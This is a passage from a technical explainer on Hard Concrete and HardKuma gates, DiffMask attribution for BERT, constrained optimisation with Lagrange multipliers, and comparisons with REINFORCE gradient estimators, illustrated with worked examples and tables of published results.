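For a fixed $u$, the gate is an ordinary function of $a$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dz}{da} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-l)\,s(1-s)}{\tau} & \text{if } 0 < \bar{s} < 1, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} < 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} > 1. \end{cases}$$

In the example with $a = -2$, the draw $u = 0.7$ gives a slope of 0.20 and $u = 0.9$ gives 0.58. The draws $u = 0.5$ and $u = 0.99$ give 0 because their stretched values stay outside the range from 0 to 1 when $a$ changes slightly. Backpropagation multiplies this slope by the slope of the divergence with respect to the gate, so any draw whose stretched value is clipped contributes no gradient from the divergence.

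Louizos and colleagues call these missing gradients a drawback of the method, but don't expect them to cause trouble. Rectified linear units, which output 0 for every negative input, have the same drawback, and most neural networks use them.

The noise lets training reopen a closed gate. Without it, the gate with $a = -2$ would have $s = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-4) = 0.018$ on every run. The gate would always be 0 with a slope of 0, so the divergence could never reopen it, even if removing the word greatly changed the prediction. With noise, 27% of draws fall between the clipping thresholds. On those draws, the model runs with the word partly present, and backpropagation can open the gate further if that would reduce the divergence.

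Louizos and colleagues plotted the gate value, averaged over 10,000 samples, against the location. The average follows a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas the noise-free gate has flat stretches at both ends. Averaging smooths out the sharp corners that each sample still has.

A closed gate becomes less likely to reopen as $a$ falls. With the same temperature and limits, about one draw in 50 is strictly between 0 and 1 at $a = -5$, and about one in 1,000 at $a = -8$. A gate with $a$ that low could stay closed for the rest of training.

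Even a gate that gets plenty of gradient may move the wrong way. Suppose the divergence is $1 - z$, so it falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the gate opens, and let each non-zero gate cost 0.7. Keeping the word costs 0.7 and removing it costs 1, so the gate should open. What happens depends on where it starts:

- At $a = -2$, raising $a$ lowers the expected divergence at a rate of 0.11 but raises the expected penalty at a rate of 0.15. Gradient descent closes the gate.
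- At $a = 2$, raising $a$ again lowers the expected divergence at a rate of 0.11, but raises the penalty at a rate of only 0.03. Gradient descent opens the gate.

Fractional values cause the problem, because a gate at 0.1 incurs the full penalty of 0.7 but removes only a tenth of the divergence. A Bernoulli gate is always 0 or 1, so its expected loss is $1 - 0.3\pi$ and gradient descent opens it from any starting point.

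This may be one reason it helps to start with open gates. Schlichtkrull and colleagues add 2 to every location at the start and call this essential for learning. De Cao and colleagues say the same about their bias of 5, explaining that an untrained gating network hasn't yet learned what to mask.

### Choosing the temperature and the limits

The temperature and the stretch limits stay fixed during training, and researchers have used quite different values. The table shows how often a gate with $a = 0$ is exactly 0, exactly 1, or in between.

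| Setting | $\tau$ | $l$ | $r$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louizos and colleagues | 2/3 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| The example gate's settings | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| PyTorch Geometric's GraphMask | 1/3 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| DiffMask | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 42% | 58% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature involves the same trade-off as with the Binary Concrete. With $l = -0.1$, $r = 1.1$ and $a = 0$, only 12% of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 0.1.

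Moving the lower limit $l$ further below 0 makes the gate exactly 0 more often for the same $a$. As $l$ rises to 0, $\log(-l/r)$ goes to minus infinity and the keep probability goes to 1 for every $a$, so exact zeros disappear and the penalty no longer depends on the parameters. The method therefore needs $l$ to be strictly negative, although the descriptions in both 2020 papers allow $l = 0$.

The upper limit matters less for attribution. De Cao and colleagues set $r = 1$, so their gates can be exactly 0 but never exactly 1. They explain that they only need to distinguish zero from non-zero. Even so, about 35% of draws exceed 0.95 at $a = 0$, and the share grows quickly as $a$ rises. Captum uses the 2017 values by default and requires $r$ to be greater than 1, so it would reject DiffMask's $r = 1$.

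There is little evidence that any of these values is best. Louizos and colleagues set the temperature to 2/3 on the recommendation of Maddison and colleagues. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report only that 1/3 worked well, and De Cao and colleagues list their values without comparing alternatives.

### Results in pruning

Louizos and colleagues tested the gates on image classifiers. They drew only one mask for each small batch of training images, although this makes the gradient noisier. They gave all the outgoing weights of a neuron one shared gate, because removing whole neurons saves more computation than removing scattered weights. The penalty for a shared gate is its keep probability times the number of weights it controls. DiffMask also shares gates, since one gate covers all the numbers in a token's vector.

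One of the networks classified handwritten digits and had 784 inputs followed by layers of 300 and 100 neurons. With the same penalty weight everywhere, pruning left 219 inputs and layers of 214 and 100 neurons, with a test error of 1.4%. Three competing methods had errors of 1.8% but left far fewer neurons in the last of these layers. One of them, for example, left 278 inputs and layers of 98 and 13 neurons. When Louizos and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each layer, their method left 266 inputs and layers of 88 and 33 neurons with an error of 1.8%, which is competitive with the other methods but not clearly better.

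They also trained a larger network on colour photographs and compared it with the same network using dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training. The error was 3.83% against 3.89% for dropout with 10 classes, and 18.75% against 18.85% with 100 classes. These differences are tiny, but pruning also reduced the expected computation as training went on.

So the gates can learn exact zeros without hurting a network's accuracy, at least at this scale. But partly open gates are a bigger problem for attribution than for pruning. When pruning, a gate that settles at 0.5 halves a weight, and training can double the weight to compensate. Attribution can't rely on this because the model being explained stays fixed.

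### In what sense the gradients are unbiased

Like the Binary Concrete, the Hard Concrete gives unbiased gradients for the relaxed objective, with its fractional gates, but not for the original objective with coin flips. Louizos and colleagues call the relaxed objective a "close surrogate" for the original. Two later papers are less careful. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say they chose the Hard Concrete because it has lower variance than REINFORCE and is "an unbiased estimator", and De Cao and colleagues write that it gives gradients without introducing biases.

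A small example shows that the two objectives can have different solutions. Suppose a classifier adds up the contributions of its words. One word contributes $+2$ and a phrase elsewhere contributes $-1$, so the original output is 1. Suppose the mask has already removed the phrase, and the replacement vector contributes nothing. With a gate $z$ on the remaining word, the output is $2z$, and its squared difference from the original is

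$$f(z) = (2z - 1)^2 .$$

The loss is 1 whether the gate is closed or open, because removing the word undershoots the original output by as much as keeping it overshoots. At $z = 0.5$ the loss is 0. Let each non-zero gate add a penalty of 0.2.

With true coin flips, removing the word gives a loss of 1 and keeping it gives a loss of 1.2. The expected loss is $1 + 0.2\pi$, which is lowest at $\pi = 0$, so the best choice is to remove the word.

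With Hard Concrete gates at $\tau = 0.5$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, the expected loss reaches its minimum of about 0.83 at a location of about $-0.3$. The keep probability there is 0.71, so gradient descent from an open gate stops with the word mostly kept, and the word's score makes it look important. Drawing more masks doesn't help, because this is the minimum of the relaxed objective.

Lowering the temperature helps but makes the gradients noisier. At $\tau = 0.1$, fractional gates are so rare that no location brings the expected loss noticeably below 1.

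The example only works if the mask has removed the phrase that balances the word. If the rest of the input is intact, a fully open gate reproduces the original output exactly, so the divergence is 0. A fractional gate incurs the same penalty and can't have a lower divergence, so it is never better than an open one. In that case the two objectives have the same best solution, although gradient descent may still fail to reach it, as in the earlier example with a penalty of 0.7.

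The PyTorch Geometric code rounds the gates to avoid fractional values. It samples the Hard Concrete gates, sets each one to 1 if it exceeds the midpoint between the smallest and largest gate in the sample and to 0 otherwise, and runs the model on the rounded mask. The backward pass ignores the rounding, as in the straight-through estimator. The explained model therefore runs with only fully open or fully closed gates, but the gradients are no longer unbiased even for the relaxed objective. The penalty also doesn't quite match the masks. With a midpoint of 0.5 and $a = 0$, a gate rounds to 1 half the time, but the code computes the penalty using a keep probability of 0.65.

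It is harder to say how much the relaxation distorts real attributions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that GraphMask's scores were close to 0 or 1, which suggests that few gates settled at intermediate values like the 0.71 above. But a gate with a score close to 0 could have closed when it should have opened.

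## 2020: DiffMask trains a gating network to remove tokens and hidden states

In pruning, each gate has its own location, which training adjusts directly. Explaining predictions requires a new mask for every sentence, so DiffMask trains small gating networks to compute the locations from the explained model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. De Cao and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a widely used language model in which every layer updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. Each layer has its own gating network and therefore its own mask. They treat the differences between these masks as evidence of how the model forms a prediction across its layers.

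### From hidden states to a mask

One training step on one sentence works like this:

1. Run the explained model on the input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Record its output $y$ and its hidden states $h^{(0)}, \dots, h^{(L)}$, where $h^{(0)}$ is the input itself. The model's weights stay frozen throughout.
2. Choose a depth $\ell$. For each layer $k$ from 0 to $\ell$, a network with one hidden layer reads the states up to $h^{(k)}$ and outputs a location $a_i^{(k)}$ for each token $i$.
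3. Draw a Hard Concrete sample from each location. De Cao and colleagues call this sample a vote, $v_i^{(k)}$.
4. Multiply each token's votes to get its gate, $z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$.
5. Mix in the replacement vector, $\hat{x}_i = z_i \cdot x_i + (1 - z_i) \cdot b$.
6. Run the frozen model again on the masked input and measure the divergence between the new output $\hat{y}$ and the original $y$.
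7. Update the gating networks and $b$ to keep fewer tokens and to keep the divergence small.

Here are some invented votes for three words of the film sentence, at depth 2.

| Token | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Gate $z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "film" | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| "brilliant" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A single vote of zero removes a token. Layer 0 removes "is" and layer 2 removes "film", while "brilliant" enters the second run with 96% of its own vector and 4% of $b$. Each extra layer multiplies the gate by another number that is at most 1, so a token removed at one depth stays removed at greater depths.

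If the votes use independent noise, the keep probability of a token is the product of the keep probabilities of its votes. The expected $L_0$ therefore still has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|_0\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(a_i^{(k)} - \tau\log\frac{-l}{r}\right).$$

The product makes it harder for a removed token to return during training. The slope of $z_i$ with respect to one vote is the product of all the others, so on the draw in the table, the zero at layer 0 blocks the divergence's gradient to the votes on "is" at layers 1 and 2. Layer 0 gets no gradient from the divergence either, because its vote is clipped. The gating networks can learn from the divergence that "is" was needed only on a draw in which every vote on it is above zero.

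### Why the gates start open

De Cao and colleagues use a temperature of $\tau = 0.2$ and stretch limits of $l = -0.2$ and $r = 1.0$, so a vote is never exactly 1. Multiplying many such votes could shrink a token's gate even if its location is high at every layer, but the low temperature mostly prevents this. At a location of 5, nearly 99% of votes exceed 0.95, and the median vote differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion.

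Training begins at about that location because the gating networks have an initial bias of 5, which gives each vote a keep probability of about 0.995. A 24-layer model has 25 votes per token at full depth, counting layer 0, so a token survives all of them with probability $0.995^{25}$, or about 0.89.

If the locations instead started near 0, each vote would have a keep probability of 0.58, and only about one token in 800,000 would survive 25 votes. In the second run, $b$ would replace nearly every token, and the divergence would almost never send a gradient to any gate. The multiplication of votes may therefore be a stronger reason to start with open gates than the paper's reason, which is that an untrained gating network hasn't learned what to mask.

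Pruning methods start in much the same way. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) sets the initial drop rate of its Hard Concrete gates to 0.01, so almost the whole network is present at first. The gates can also start less open. In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) adapted DiffMask to image classifiers that process a picture as a grid of patches. They multiply 14 votes per patch and choose initial settings that mask about 30% of the patches.

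### The constraint and its multiplier

The training problem is the erasure problem from the first section, now averaged over random masks and solved for a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ at once. Writing $\phi$ for the parameters of the gating networks, it is

$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|_0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}]\big] \le m \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{D}.$$

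Gradient descent can't handle a hard limit like this directly. De Cao and colleagues therefore use Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraint into the loss with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\phi,\, b}\ \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|_0\big] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}]\big] - m\big) \Big).$$

The gating networks and $b$ take steps that lower this expression, while $\lambda$ takes steps that raise it. The slope with respect to $\lambda$ is just the amount by which the divergence exceeds $m$. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, write out the resulting rule for pruning with Hard Concrete gates. With DiffMask's constraint and a step size $\eta$, it becomes

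$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(D - m)\big).$$

If the masked outputs differ from the originals by more than the allowed margin, $\lambda$ rises and the gates start to open. If they differ by less, $\lambda$ falls and the $L_0$ term closes more gates.

The coin-flip gate from the first section, with keep probability $\pi$ and a divergence of 2 when the word is missing, shows how $\lambda$ determines which words are kept. Leaving out the constant $-\lambda m$, the expected loss is now $\pi + 2\lambda(1-\pi)$, which has a slope of $1 - 2\lambda$ in $\pi$. The gate therefore opens if $\lambda$ is above 0.5 and closes if it is below. A word whose removal causes a divergence of only 0.1 is kept only if $\lambda$ is above 10. In general, a word is kept if removing it causes a divergence of more than $1/\lambda$. Nalmpantis and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 20. At that value,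 a patch is kept if it reduces the divergence by more than 0.05, assuming that the effects of different patches add up.

Now $\lambda$ can change, and we take the first of these words with $m = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gate closes and the divergence rises towards 2, far above the limit $m$, so $\lambda$ increases. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.5, the gate opens, the divergence drops below 0.1, and $\lambda$ falls. The gate and $\lambda$ balance at $\pi = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, where the word is missing in 5% of draws and the average divergence is exactly 0.1.

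They may oscillate around that point for a while before settling, or never settle. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw such oscillations in their pruning experiments, but the oscillations died down quickly.

A fixed penalty would avoid this by using one value of $\lambda$ throughout, but to choose that value we'd need to know in advance how much divergence each word is responsible for, which is what the method is supposed to find out. The limit $m$ is much easier to interpret. The classifier gave the film sentence a 0.98 probability of being positive. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, and $m = 0.1$, as in VISION DIFFMASK, the limit allows that probability to fall to about 0.85.

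Experiments by Gallego-Posada and colleagues support the preference for a limit over a penalty. When they pruned an image classifier with a fixed penalty, more than 80% of the gates stayed active as they varied the penalty over several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. When they set a limit on the share of active gates instead, the network consistently reached it.

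Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, repeated one of these pruning experiments, aiming to keep half of a network's parameters. They needed seven training runs to find a penalty that came within one percentage point of that target, whereas a constrained method can do it in a single run. Another test is closer to DiffMask because it constrains a model's outputs, requiring an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. The multiplier reached this target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, but no fixed penalty from the same range of values did. The paper was written to argue for constraints, and none of these experiments involved attribution, but the difficulty with the penalty doesn't depend on what the gates are for.

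Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, had already trained text masks with a Lagrange multiplier. They minimised the classifier's loss subject to a target for how much text the mask should select, which suits readers who want a justification of a certain length. DiffMask instead minimises the number of tokens kept, subject to a limit on how much the output may change, so the mask can keep many words when the prediction depends on them.

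DiffMask's constraint is meant to hold for every sentence, but there is only one $\lambda$ for the whole dataset, and it responds to the total. If two sentences have divergences of 0 and 0.2, their average is 0.1, so with $m = 0.1$ the multiplier stops changing even though the second sentence is at twice the limit. Averaging over masks also hides violations. In the one-word example, the constraint holds at $\pi = 0.95$, but the divergence is 2 whenever the word is removed. A mask from a trained DiffMask therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's prediction for a given sentence is preserved, and anyone who relies on one should run the model again with the mask applied to check.

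Another problem is that $\lambda$ rises much more easily than it falls. A divergence can't be negative, so a plain gradient step can lower $\lambda$ by at most $\eta m$, but there is no such limit on how much a step can raise it. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $m = 0.1$, one batch with a divergence of 1.1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.3, and undoing that takes at least ten batches. In the meantime, the gates keep tokens they could drop.

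Gallego-Posada and colleagues describe the same build-up in pruning and reset the multiplier to 0 as soon as the constraint holds. I doubt this would suit DiffMask. With $\lambda = 0$ only the $L_0$ term is left, so all the gates begin to close, and a gate that has closed far enough rarely gets enough gradient to reopen.

### Masking hidden states

In a second version, DiffMask removes hidden states instead of input tokens. Choose a layer $\ell$. A gating network reads only that layer's states and outputs one gate for each of them, and the closed gates swap in a replacement vector learned for that layer:

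$$\hat{h}_i^{(\ell)} = z_i^{(\ell)} \cdot h_i^{(\ell)} + \big(1 - z_i^{(\ell)}\big) \cdot b^{(\ell)}.$$

The model then computes the remaining layers and the output from the altered states. DiffMask does not multiply votes here, because De Cao and colleagues want to test whether a state contains enough information to predict its own usefulness.

The two versions measure different things. Removing "brilliant" from the input removes it from the entire computation. By layer 8, the model may have already copied information from the word into other tokens' states, and removing the word's own state there leaves those copies in place. The prediction may therefore no longer depend on that state, even though the word was essential.

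### Results on BERT

De Cao and colleagues first tested the method on BERT with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They compared the model's F1 score before and after masking.

| | Share masked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0% | 37.9% |
| Input tokens | 46.3% | 38.3% |
| Hidden states | 67.6% | 38.9% |

BERT performs about as well when nearly half of its input tokens or about two thirds of its hidden states are removed. We would expect a larger share of hidden states to be removable if information spreads between tokens, since the model then holds several copies of it.

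The small gains in F1 are best read as almost no change rather than as improvements, and even a nearly constant F1 is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. F1 compares the model's labels with human labels, while a faithful mask should preserve the model's own predictions, including its errors. Two sets of predictions can have nearly the same F1 and still disagree on many sentences. Some labels did change here, because F1 is not identical in all three rows. The divergence, which training limits directly, better measures whether a mask preserves a prediction.

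They also trained the gating networks from five random starting points. The attributions, which range from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.05 for tokens and 0.03 for hidden states. These averages are low, but a few tokens could still vary widely between runs. For example, a token that scores 1 in four runs and 0 in the fifth has a standard deviation of 0.4. If one token in eight varied this much and the runs agreed completely on the rest, the average would be 0.05.

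The second dataset was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by marking a span of text in a passage. In one example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage mentions two American football teams. The Panthers practised at San Jose State and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott.

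Two competing attribution methods attributed the prediction mostly to the answer itself, "Stanford University", a result that De Cao and colleagues call misleading. DiffMask also gave high scores to other named entities and to the word for practising in both sentences, which is plausible for a model that has to tell two teams and several places apart.

In the 24-layer model, the masks keep "Santa Clara Marriott" through the lower half of the network and drop it only at layers 13 to 16. According to De Cao and colleagues, the model needs this many layers to determine that the Broncos' hotel is irrelevant to the question.

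### Do the masks show what a layer "knows"?

That reading borrows its argument from probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict some property from a model's hidden states. If the classifier succeeds, the states must contain information about the property. DiffMask's gating networks predict whether the model can do without a token. If they can do this from layer 16 but not from layer 12, the model seems to compute between those layers that the token is irrelevant. In a digit-counting task where De Cao and colleagues knew how the model worked, the masks changed at the expected layer.

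Part of the pattern comes from the design, though. The gate is a product of votes, so the number of surviving tokens can only fall with depth. A heatmap in which words gradually disappear would look like a decision taking shape whatever the model was doing, so the evidence lies in the layer at which each word disappears.

If a word is removed at layer 3, the gating network may have relied on information about this sentence in the hidden states, or it may have learned that words of this kind are rarely needed. A gating network trained on thousands of film reviews can drop "the" at layer 0 without relying on the model's processing. Even if the information is specific to the sentence, the model may never use it, because only the gating network was trained to extract it.

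A word that stays is even harder to interpret. The model may need it, the information that it's dispensable may already be present in a form that a network with one hidden layer can't read, or the gate may have failed to close for one of the reasons in the previous section. The 13 to 16 layers for "Santa Clara Marriott" are therefore best taken as an upper limit, since the information may have been available much earlier.

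A more serious problem appears near the top of the model, where the hidden states contain the prediction itself. A gating network that can decode "positive" from the last layer could keep "brilliant", drop "moving" and satisfy the constraint, even if the model used both words. This would be the same hindsight bias that DiffMask is supposed to avoid. The objective doesn't rule it out, so the protection has to come from the small size of the gating networks and from training them on the whole dataset. Training on the whole dataset clearly matters, since masks fitted to single examples pruned far too much.

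Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a learned mask can be badly misleading. They studied a method in which one network selects pixels from images of handwritten digits and a second network, trained alongside it, identifies the digit from those pixels. The pair reached 96.0% accuracy with only one pixel selected per image, because the first network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

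DiffMask is safe from this trick because BERT is frozen and can't learn such a code. For frozen models, Jethani and colleagues object, as Hase and colleagues do, that masked inputs don't resemble the training data. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) also find that choosing what to fill in for removed features causes problems across this family of methods. They got more reasonable explanations by filling in several alternatives.

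Jethani and colleagues also prove that jointly trained methods leave out features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. When troponin is abnormal, doctors should judge a patient's risk from a heart scan, but when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative.

The proof doesn't cover frozen models, but something similar can happen with them. Suppose a frozen model treats the replacement vector as a normal troponin value. The mask can then drop the test for every patient whose troponin is normal without changing the output, even though the model used the test to determine which inputs to use next. The same could happen with a question word such as "where" in SQuAD.

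Sometimes there is also more than one correct mask. Nalmpantis and colleagues trained a model to count the red patches in a three-by-three grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. The red patches are enough to get the count, but so are the non-red patches, because the total is always nine. They accept either set as a faithful explanation, and VISION DIFFMASK was the only method they tested that consistently found one of them. But if the mask keeps the red patches, we don't know whether the model counted those or subtracted the number of other patches from nine.

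The version that masks hidden states gives more direct evidence for claims about layers. Dropping "Santa Clara Marriott" from the input based on layer 16 tests whether the model could have answered without ever seeing the hotel, but not whether it stops using the hotel at that layer. Replacing the hotel's hidden states at layer 16 does test this, at least in part, because the later layers then have to produce the answer without them. If the answer stays the same, those layers didn't need the states, although they may still have used them when available.

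## 2019 to 2020: why the relaxation beat REINFORCE

DiffMask could have trained its gates with REINFORCE instead of the Hard Concrete. De Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on a small classifier, and the Hard Concrete produced better masks. A calculation with 25 gates shows a likely reason.

### Twenty-five gates and one loss

Suppose a sentence has 25 words, each with an independent gate that is open with probability 0.5. The loss is 5 when every gate is closed, and each open gate lowers it by 0.2. We leave out the $L_0$ penalty because its gradient is exact under either method. The true gradient for each logit is $-0.2 \times 0.25 = -0.05$, the same as for the single gate in the section on REINFORCE.

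The best constant reward baseline for REINFORCE here is the average loss, 2.5. The estimate for gate $i$ is then

$$-0.05 \;-\; 0.2\,(z_i - 0.5)\sum_{j \neq i} (z_j - 0.5).$$

The $-0.05$ is the true gradient. The rest comes from the other 24 gates and averages to zero, but its standard deviation is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 0.245$, nearly five times the gradient's magnitude. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time, and averaging 24 draws reduces the standard error to the gradient's magnitude.

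With $n$ such gates, one usable gradient takes $n - 1$ draws. The longest inputs De Cao and colleagues used for question answering had 384 tokens, which would require 383 draws.

Backpropagation through Hard Concrete gates computes a separate slope for each gate. In this example the estimate for gate $i$ is $-0.2\,dz_i/da_i$, which doesn't depend on the other gates. With $a = 0$, $\tau = 0.5$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, the estimate is 0 in the 46% of draws where clipping applies and between $-0.037$ and $-0.12$ in the rest. For any sentence length, its average is about $-0.046$ and its standard deviation is about 0.047. The average differs slightly from $-0.05$ because fractional gates change the objective.

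This comparison is slightly unfair to REINFORCE, which only needs to run the explained model forwards. The Hard Concrete also needs a backward pass, which usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes. With the same computation, REINFORCE could average three draws, which would reduce its standard deviation to 0.14, still three times that of the Hard Concrete.

### When words cover for each other

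The example assumes that each word has a fixed effect on the loss. Now suppose that "brilliant" and "moving" can stand in for each other, so their part of the loss is $(1 - z_1)(1 - z_2)$, which is 1 if both words are missing and 0 if either is fully present. With binary gates that are open half the time, the true gradient for "brilliant" is $-0.125$.

The slope for "brilliant" is now $-(1 - z_2)\,dz_1/da_1$, which depends on the draw for "moving". If the gate on "moving" is fully open, "brilliant" gets no gradient from this term. The Hard Concrete estimate averages about $-0.115$, with a standard deviation of 0.18. REINFORCE with its best constant baseline also has a standard deviation of 0.18 on these two words alone, so the relaxation has no advantage there.

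The difference comes from the other words in the sentence. If 23 other words each lower the loss by 0.2, REINFORCE's standard deviation for "brilliant" rises to 0.30, while the Hard Concrete's stays at 0.18. The relaxation therefore helps most when a sentence contains many words that don't affect each other's importance. If every word interacted with every other, the relaxation's advantage could be much smaller.

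### Testing against the best possible masks

De Cao and colleagues trained a classifier with one recurrent layer (a GRU, which reads a sentence word by word) on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For sentences of up to 25 words, they found the best masks by exhaustive search. This gave them correct answers to compare against, which attribution experiments rarely have.

This test compared the Hard Concrete and REINFORCE without amortisation. Instead of training a gating network, each method optimised a separate set of gate parameters for each sentence. The REINFORCE version used a moving average of past losses as its reward baseline.

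| | REINFORCE | Hard Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal mask | 8.83% | 32.67% |
| Precision | 74.69% | 81.26% |
| Recall | 80.82% | 85.89% |
| F1 | 73.57% | 80.75% |
| $L_0$ | 33.13 | 30.58 |

Precision, recall and F1 measure how closely the tokens in each mask match those in the exact solution. The $L_0$ values must be percentages of tokens kept, since no sentence has more than 25 words. The Hard Concrete found an optimal mask almost four times as often as REINFORCE, and its masks were slightly smaller.

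Still, two thirds of the Hard Concrete masks were not optimal. Fractional gates probably explain some of these failures, because they can change the best solution or stop gradient descent from reaching it. A mask also counts as suboptimal even if only one word is wrong, and the average F1 suggests that many were close. When several masks tie for the smallest, as in the film sentence, F1 may even penalise an optimal mask that differs from the reference mask.

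The smaller $L_0$ is weak evidence by itself, since a method can keep fewer words by letting the prediction change more, and the published results don't include the divergence for either method. The share of optimal masks is better evidence because an optimal mask has to satisfy the constraint.

The test favoured REINFORCE in one respect, because each sentence was optimised separately and the moving average could track that sentence's typical loss. In the 25-gate example, the average loss is the best constant baseline. When a gating network is trained on thousands of sentences, the loss scale differs from one sentence to the next, so a single moving average would fit most of them badly and REINFORCE would need a baseline that depends on the sentence. De Cao and colleagues didn't compare the two methods in this setting, although it is the one DiffMask is designed for.

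The test also measures only how well each method solves the erasure problem. Even the exact solution can be a poor explanation, as the "Tesla" question showed.

### HardKuma: a second way to get exact zeros

A year earlier, Bastings and colleagues had replaced REINFORCE in the word-selection system of Lei and colleagues. They applied the stretching and clipping of Louizos and colleagues to a different distribution, the Kumaraswamy, and called the result HardKuma.

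The Kumaraswamy distribution covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and has two positive shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To sample a gate, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then stretch and clip the following value as in the Hard Concrete:

$$k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The chance of an exact zero again has a simple formula:

$$P(z = 0) = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{-l}{r-l}\right)^{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}.$$

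With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, a Hard Kumaraswamy gate is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. As with the Hard Concrete, the expected $L_0$ is differentiable, and gradients pass through any draw that isn't clipped.

The main difference is that the network sets both of the Kumaraswamy's shape parameters for every word, whereas the Hard Concrete has one location per gate and a fixed temperature. Bastings and colleagues chose the Kumaraswamy because it resembles the familiar Beta distribution and can change smoothly from one peak to two. The drawback is that it can settle into a peak in the middle. At $\alpha = \beta = 5$, more than 99% of draws are fractional and hardly any are zero. A Hard Concrete gate with a temperature below 1 can't form such a peak.

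On the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their own version of the REINFORCE model. Both models selected 13% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. The table gives the percentage of selected words that annotators also marked as relevant.

| | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, reimplemented | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

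The gain on palate is large, and it isn't due to a poor reimplementation, since the original model scored 80.2. On film reviews with five sentiment classes, HardKuma reached 45.84% test accuracy using about 40% of the text, compared with 42.22% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for a classifier given the full text. HardKuma was more accurate than REINFORCE at every selection rate on the validation data, and it dropped relatively more neutral words.

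The two models differed in more than the gradient estimator. HardKuma used a Lagrange multiplier to reach a chosen selection rate, while the REINFORCE model used a fixed penalty on the number of sampled words. Bastings and colleagues tried a multiplier with REINFORCE, but training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. That instability is a practical argument for the relaxation, though it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Bastings and colleagues also trained the classifier together with the masks, whereas DiffMask explains frozen models.

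Bastings and colleagues also used HardKuma inside a model, for the attention weights of a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Only 8.5% of the weights were non-zero, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%.

In *Learnt Sparsification for Interpretable Graph Neural Networks*, Rathee, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later used HardKuma to remove edges from graphs. On a citation network of medical papers, they removed more than 80% of the edges and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. They ruled out REINFORCE for its variance and the straight-through estimator for its bias, so their result shows that HardKuma can prune heavily but adds no evidence that HardKuma beats REINFORCE.

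### Better versions of REINFORCE

A moving-average baseline is a fairly basic way to reduce variance, and stronger unbiased estimators already existed by 2020.

The leave-one-out baseline draws several masks for the same input sentence and compares each mask's loss with the average loss of the others. It needs no running average and adapts to each sentence.

*ARM* (2018), short for augment-REINFORCE-merge, also avoids a learned baseline. It draws one uniform number $u_i$ per gate and builds two masks from it. One mask opens gate $i$ if $u_i < \pi_i$ and the other opens it if $u_i > 1 - \pi_i$, so both use the correct probabilities. The gradient estimate for that gate is

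$$\big[f(z^{\text{other}}) - f(z^{\text{one}})\big]\left(u_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Here are the results for the 25-gate example.

| Estimator | Passes through the model | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 forward | −0.05 | 1.27 |
| REINFORCE, best constant baseline | 1 forward | −0.05 | 0.245 |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out with two masks | 2 forward | −0.05 | 0.25 |
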